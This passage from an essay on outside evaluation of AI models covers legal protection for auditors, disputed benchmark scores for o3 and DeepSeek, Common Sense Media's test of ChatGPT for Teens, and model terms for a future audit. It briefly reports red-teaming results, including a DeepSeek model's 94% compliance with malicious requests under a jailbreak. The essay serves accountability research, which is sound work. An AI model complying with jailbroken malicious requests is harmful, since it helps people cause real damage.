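A court or regulator can end up examining the auditor instead of the developer. On 23 April 2026, the judge in the Texas case ordered Media Matters to hand over lists of employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). Media Matters is also fighting an FTC investigation in court. The ACLU of DC supports the group and treats the investigation as a threat to press freedom (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

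These cases don't show that Media Matters designed its test well. An auditor can reduce the risk by stating exactly how the test account behaved and limiting the headline to what the test can prove. But a small group could run out of money long before a court considered whether its test was well designed.

### Legal protection for good-faith tests

Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* identifies several US laws that can deter outside auditors. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote to punish hacking, is the most intimidating because it carries criminal penalties. Copyright law can restrict the collection of training data, and terms of service can forbid testing altogether. Consumer Reports wants Congress to create safe harbours that would protect auditors from liability if they test in good faith and meet certain conditions.

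Researchers have already reduced some of the risk that the hacking law poses to auditors. Four academics, including Wilson and his pymetrics co-author Alan Mislove, challenged the law because they wanted to create false profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under that law. But a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the auditor's account.

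For AI models, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The legal protection is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. The technical protection is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. This matters because safety tests often look like misuse. A researcher has to ask a chatbot how to make a weapon to check whether it will explain, and an automated filter may block the account before the test is finished.

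A developer can fairly object that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could review suspensions afterwards. A safe harbour could also protect only auditors who collect no more personal data than they need, avoid damaging the service and warn the developer about dangerous faults before publishing.

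The EU now has something close to a safe harbour for public data. In its decision against X, the Commission found that a contract can't forbid qualified researchers to scrape what anyone can see on the platform. They don't need permission, which could have helped AlgorithmWatch in 2021. They still have to protect personal data, and a platform may block them until they prove they qualify. Marsh and Seiling point out that it's still unclear how a researcher can challenge a platform that wrongly refuses them.

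## Agree the terms before testing a frontier model

Courts and regulators usually step in after a dispute has begun, and they can take years. By then the developer may have replaced a frontier model several times. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so a nine-week evaluation of GLM-5.2 that started on its release date would have been finished after GLM-5.3 was out.

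Frontier models are difficult to test for reasons besides speed. One model often sits behind many products, so a finding about one product may not hold for another. Scores also depend on the computing budget (how long the model may work on a problem) and on tools such as a web browser. If a test shows that a model can help with a serious attack, the best evidence may be too dangerous to publish. The checks that worked for COMPAS and Rekognition still apply, but for frontier models they are much easier to make before the test than afterwards.

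### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The next-best model had solved about 2%. In April 2025, days after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch ran its own test and found that o3 solved about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

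The main explanation was in OpenAI's announcement, where its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing on each question. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describes the figure as probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing than the public one. OpenAI said it had tuned the public version for speed.

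The problems had changed too. Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems, but OpenAI's figure probably came from an earlier set of 180, where a score of 25% means 45 solved. If the public model had solved the same 45 and none of the 110 others, it would still have scored nearly 16%, so harder new problems can't explain the whole drop. Chance can't either, since the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 7 points. That leaves the computing budget and the model version, and outsiders couldn't separate their effects because OpenAI never released the December version.

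OpenAI's figure was therefore probably correct for the system it tested, and its December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's. But somebody who read "o3 scores 25%" and then paid for o3 got a weaker system. Stating the compute budget and model version beside the number would have prevented most of the argument.

Epoch's independence was also in question. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, and concedes that Epoch had not been clear enough about the relationship. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and that only a verbal agreement stopped it from training on them.

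Epoch still published a number that embarrassed its funder. Access to the problems is a separate concern, because a model could score well without being good at mathematics if its developer has seen them, so Epoch kept some problems from OpenAI. If a model does equally well on the problems its developer has seen and on those it hasn't, the access probably made no difference. On its results page, Epoch says that only 12 of the 338 problems in the current set are public, but the "private" problems are not necessarily hidden from OpenAI.

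Models have since nearly solved the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The gap between 10% and 25% is no longer evidence of what AI can do, but the same argument can start again over any new benchmark where a bigger budget raises the score.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

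On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. It is a collection of settings, instructions and filters rather than a new model, and ChatGPT applies them to accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child seems to be in danger.

The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families about technology, had spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch. It repeated the tests afterwards, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

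The rating is based partly on 390 prompts about mental health. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource.

| Response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
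| Gave at least one crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed just over a quarter of the warranted referrals after the launch. It generally did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound.

The evidence that the teen mode made things worse is weaker. With 201 prompts, the margin of error on a before-and-after difference is about 8 or 9 points, or somewhat less because both tests used the same prompts. The 3-point fall in the share of responses with any resource is well within that margin, while the 10-point fall in the share with hotlines is probably real. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new settings may not be the cause. The institute also did not calculate how often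 its graders agreed.

### The dispute over the parental alerts

The most alarming result was that no parent's account received an alert. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played teenagers who talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Linking accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks that the adult really is the parent. The institute learned that linking takes about three hours only after it gave OpenAI a draft before publication. OpenAI has since added the waiting time to its help pages.

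The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its conclusion. Writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says that the alerts also failed "well beyond that window". The published note leaves out the most important number, which is how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours when the conversation began.

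The sample wouldn't have to be large. If alerts worked in 90% of these conversations, the chance of getting none from five such accounts would be one in 100,000. Five accounts without an alert would therefore be enough to show that the alerts were unreliable, but not to estimate how unreliable, since they could still work as much as 45% of the time. OpenAI's records should show when each link took effect, so a list of the accounts and their start times would settle the question.

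Some news reports used a less helpful number. Tech Times UK's headline, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), came from a different part of the study, in which testers sent 450 prompts from one account over several weeks. Nobody would expect a separate alert for every prompt, and the psychiatrists had judged that 199 of the 450 did not warrant a crisis resource. Both alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. A better denominator would be the number of separate conversations that warranted alerting a parent.

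The institute inferred from the difference between this account and the new ones that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the older account had also been linked for much longer and was paid, while the new ones were free. Any of these differences could explain the alerts. Testers could separate them by linking free and paid accounts, using them only for homework for two weeks, and then running the same conversations.

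OpenAI had three other objections, which Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, sets out:

- **Age prediction.** Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, wrote like young teenagers and eventually said they were 13, but ChatGPT did not switch them to the teen mode within seven days. OpenAI said that its system can take up to two weeks. The test shows that such a child can go a week without the full protections, but not that the switch never comes.
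- **Study Hours.** Parents can set times when ChatGPT tutors their child instead of giving answers. The institute counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave this mode, and OpenAI said it had designed the feature that way. More testing can't resolve this, since both sides agree on what the product does. They disagree about what parents should expect from it.
- **Crisis hotlines.** OpenAI said that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotlines displayed to under-18s over the same period.

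The hotline figures may not conflict. In the institute's own results, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. If real teenagers ask about drugs more often than the institute's testers did, the overall figure could rise even as depressed teenagers see fewer hotlines. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that didn't warrant one, so a higher overall figure doesn't necessarily mean better replies. OpenAI would need to publish the rate by topic, counting only conversations that called for a hotline.

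The institute takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. As with Epoch, the money evidently did not prevent a harsh result. The institute let OpenAI comment on a draft, but OpenAI had no say over the findings.

Most of the factual dispute is about two waiting times, three hours for linking and two weeks for age prediction. The institute had published a list of open questions, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, before it began testing the new mode. A written answer from OpenAI about how long each feature takes to start working would have made the test much harder to dismiss.

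### DeepSeek and models with public weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. DeepSeek can't change or withdraw that copy, or recognise an auditor and give them different responses. Critics can rerun the auditor's test years later on exactly the same model.

The US government has evaluated several of these models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

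The announcement was openly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Hartford objected in a personal blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors, surveillance or malicious code in the weights. This is a fair answer to people who claimed online that the report had found such things, but it doesn't affect the 94%, which is about how easily users can misuse the model. Because the weights are public, a critic who doubts that number can test it by running the model, although the result may not hold for a company that adds its own filters.

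CAISI's next major DeepSeek evaluation left much less room for argument about settings. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to rule out a setup mistake. This is a good way to begin any evaluation, because a developer can't easily blame the configuration once the auditor has reproduced the developer's own score with it. CAISI also stated its token budgets (limits on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the model may process) and committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results.

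It concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's figures put the gap at about two months. The two sides differed mainly in their choice of tests. The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models V4 roughly matched in DeepSeek's figures.

| CAISI's benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
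| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Mathematics, three competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |

The two models are close on the first four rows, with V4 slightly ahead in mathematics. Nearly all of V4's deficit comes from the last three rows. Those three tests make up half of the overall score because CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and two of those areas contain only one test each. PortBench and the abstract puzzles are not public. CAISI put together the cybersecurity test itself and estimated V4's score from only some of the tasks.

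There is good reason to keep tests secret, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A model that does well on familiar tests and badly on new ones may have been trained on the familiar questions, though V4 may just be worse at the kinds of task in the new tests. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests that matter most to the conclusion, even though they can rerun the model. CAISI could let a second institute run the private tests, and critics can write new tests of the same type and give them to both models.

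The choice of weights should be examined as closely as any other choice of measure. A company that wants help with science homework could reasonably call the two models equal, but one that wants an agent to rewrite old software should give PortBench more weight.

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not of the US government, which wants American companies to stay ahead. In June 2026, US Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report about the White House reining in the unit. These ties are a reason to check CAISI's work, though some of its results count in its favour. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

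### Proposals and rules for outside evaluations

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposals on the way security researchers report software faults. It calls for rules of conduct for researchers and a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce the problem. Developers would run programmes that accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and would offer researchers a safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. This is especially useful for frontier models, because a flaw in one model can appear in dozens of products, and some flaws also work on rival companies' models.

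A flaw report can show that a failure exists and help get it fixed, but it isn't designed to establish how often a product fails or whether a company's safety claims are true. To answer those questions, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes giving auditors inside access and defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The lowest level is the proposed baseline for frontier developers, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

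The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already sets some terms for outside testing. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for the models with the greatest risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access for research after release and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. They can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 working days, unless publishing would increase the danger.

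The 30-day limit gives a developer time to fix a problem without letting it suppress the result. But the exemptions let the developer make the first judgement about whether its model needs an outside evaluation. Signing is also optional, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

People often object to the cost of all these schemes, though computing may not be the largest part of it. CAISI's cybersecurity test has 285 tasks. If a model wrote a million tokens on each, a full run would cost about $1,000 at DeepSeek's list price of $3.48 per million. Paying specialists to write tasks and grade answers costs far more, as does secure access to a company's systems. A small developer could struggle to pay for a full audit, and a small campaign group could struggle even to take part.

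Developers also object that evaluators could leak trade secrets or dangerous material. That is a good reason to withhold details, but not scores. Critics of the schemes worry that an evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays will go easy on it to get hired again. Full payment in advance and a guaranteed right to publish, as in the pymetrics contract, reduce that risk. A fund that several companies pay into, with someone other than the companies choosing the evaluator, would reduce it further.

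### A page of terms for an invented evaluation

Suppose a developer states that its new model completes fewer than 10% of a certain class of computer-intrusion tasks, and that it therefore doesn't need tighter controls on who can use it. A university laboratory wants to check. Before the test, the two sides sign a page of terms:

| Term | What the two sides agree | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
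| Product and version | The laboratory tests the API version dated 3 November. The developer keeps it available for 90 days after publication. | Wrong product, or a result that nobody can repeat, as with withdrawn versions of GPT-4 |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, a command line and no web access. The laboratory first reproduces one of the developer's published scores. | Wrong settings, as with Rekognition's threshold |
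| Waiting times | The developer lists every feature that takes time to start working, and how long it takes. | Testing too early, as with ChatGPT for Teens |
| Budget | One million tokens per task. The laboratory also reports the score at 100,000. | Two scores from different budgets, as with o3 |
| Measure | Share of 200 tasks completed at the first attempt. The developer never sees 50 of the tasks. | Rival definitions of success, and training on the test |
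| Time to reply | The developer has 15 working days to correct errors in a draft. The laboratory prints its reply in full. | Complaints of unfair treatment, and errors that one email could have fixed |
| Right to publish | The laboratory publishes whatever the result. It may withhold dangerous details, but not scores. | Suppression of a bad result |
| Stored logs | Both sides keep every input, output, time and version record for a year. | Arguments about what happened, as with the linked accounts |
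| Third party | A named expert, acceptable to both and paid in advance, may inspect the developer's unpublished data and the withheld files. | A rebuttal based on figures that nobody else can see |

The terms should also specify which results would support or refute the claim. With 200 tasks and the usual 95% confidence interval, 30 or more completed tasks would put the whole interval above 10% and refute the claim. Thirteen or fewer would put it all below 10% and support the claim. Anything from 14 to 29 would be inconclusive. If both sides find that range too wide, they can use 800 tasks, which would narrow the inconclusive range from roughly 7–15% of tasks completed to 8–12%. They should decide this before anyone knows which side would benefit from the extra tasks.

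Suppose the model completes 36 tasks, or 18%, and the developer replies that its own tests found 6%. Without the terms, the dispute could remain unresolved for months, since nobody outside the company can see those tests. With them, the named expert reads the logs and reports that the company allowed 100,000 tokens per task. The laboratory's own score at that limit was 8%, which is compatible with 6%. Both sides measured correctly, but the developer's claim is true only for an attacker who stops early. Since a million tokens may cost a few dollars, the 18% is more relevant to the decision about access.

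Even after agreeing to the page, the two sides may disagree about whether 10% is a sensible limit or whether the 200 tasks resemble what real attackers do. The expert could also make a mistake or have a conflict of interest, so the terms should require a short public statement of what the expert saw, including the counts, and of any payments the expert received from either side in recent years.

Many developers will refuse to sign anything, and many outside auditors won't want to negotiate with a company they intend to criticise. An auditor can still write the page of terms alone, send it to the developer before testing, and publish it with the date. The developer can then say that the version is about to change or that an account needs three hours to activate. If the developer raises such a point only after reading the results, the auditor should still check whether it is right, but can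 show that the developer could have raised it earlier.
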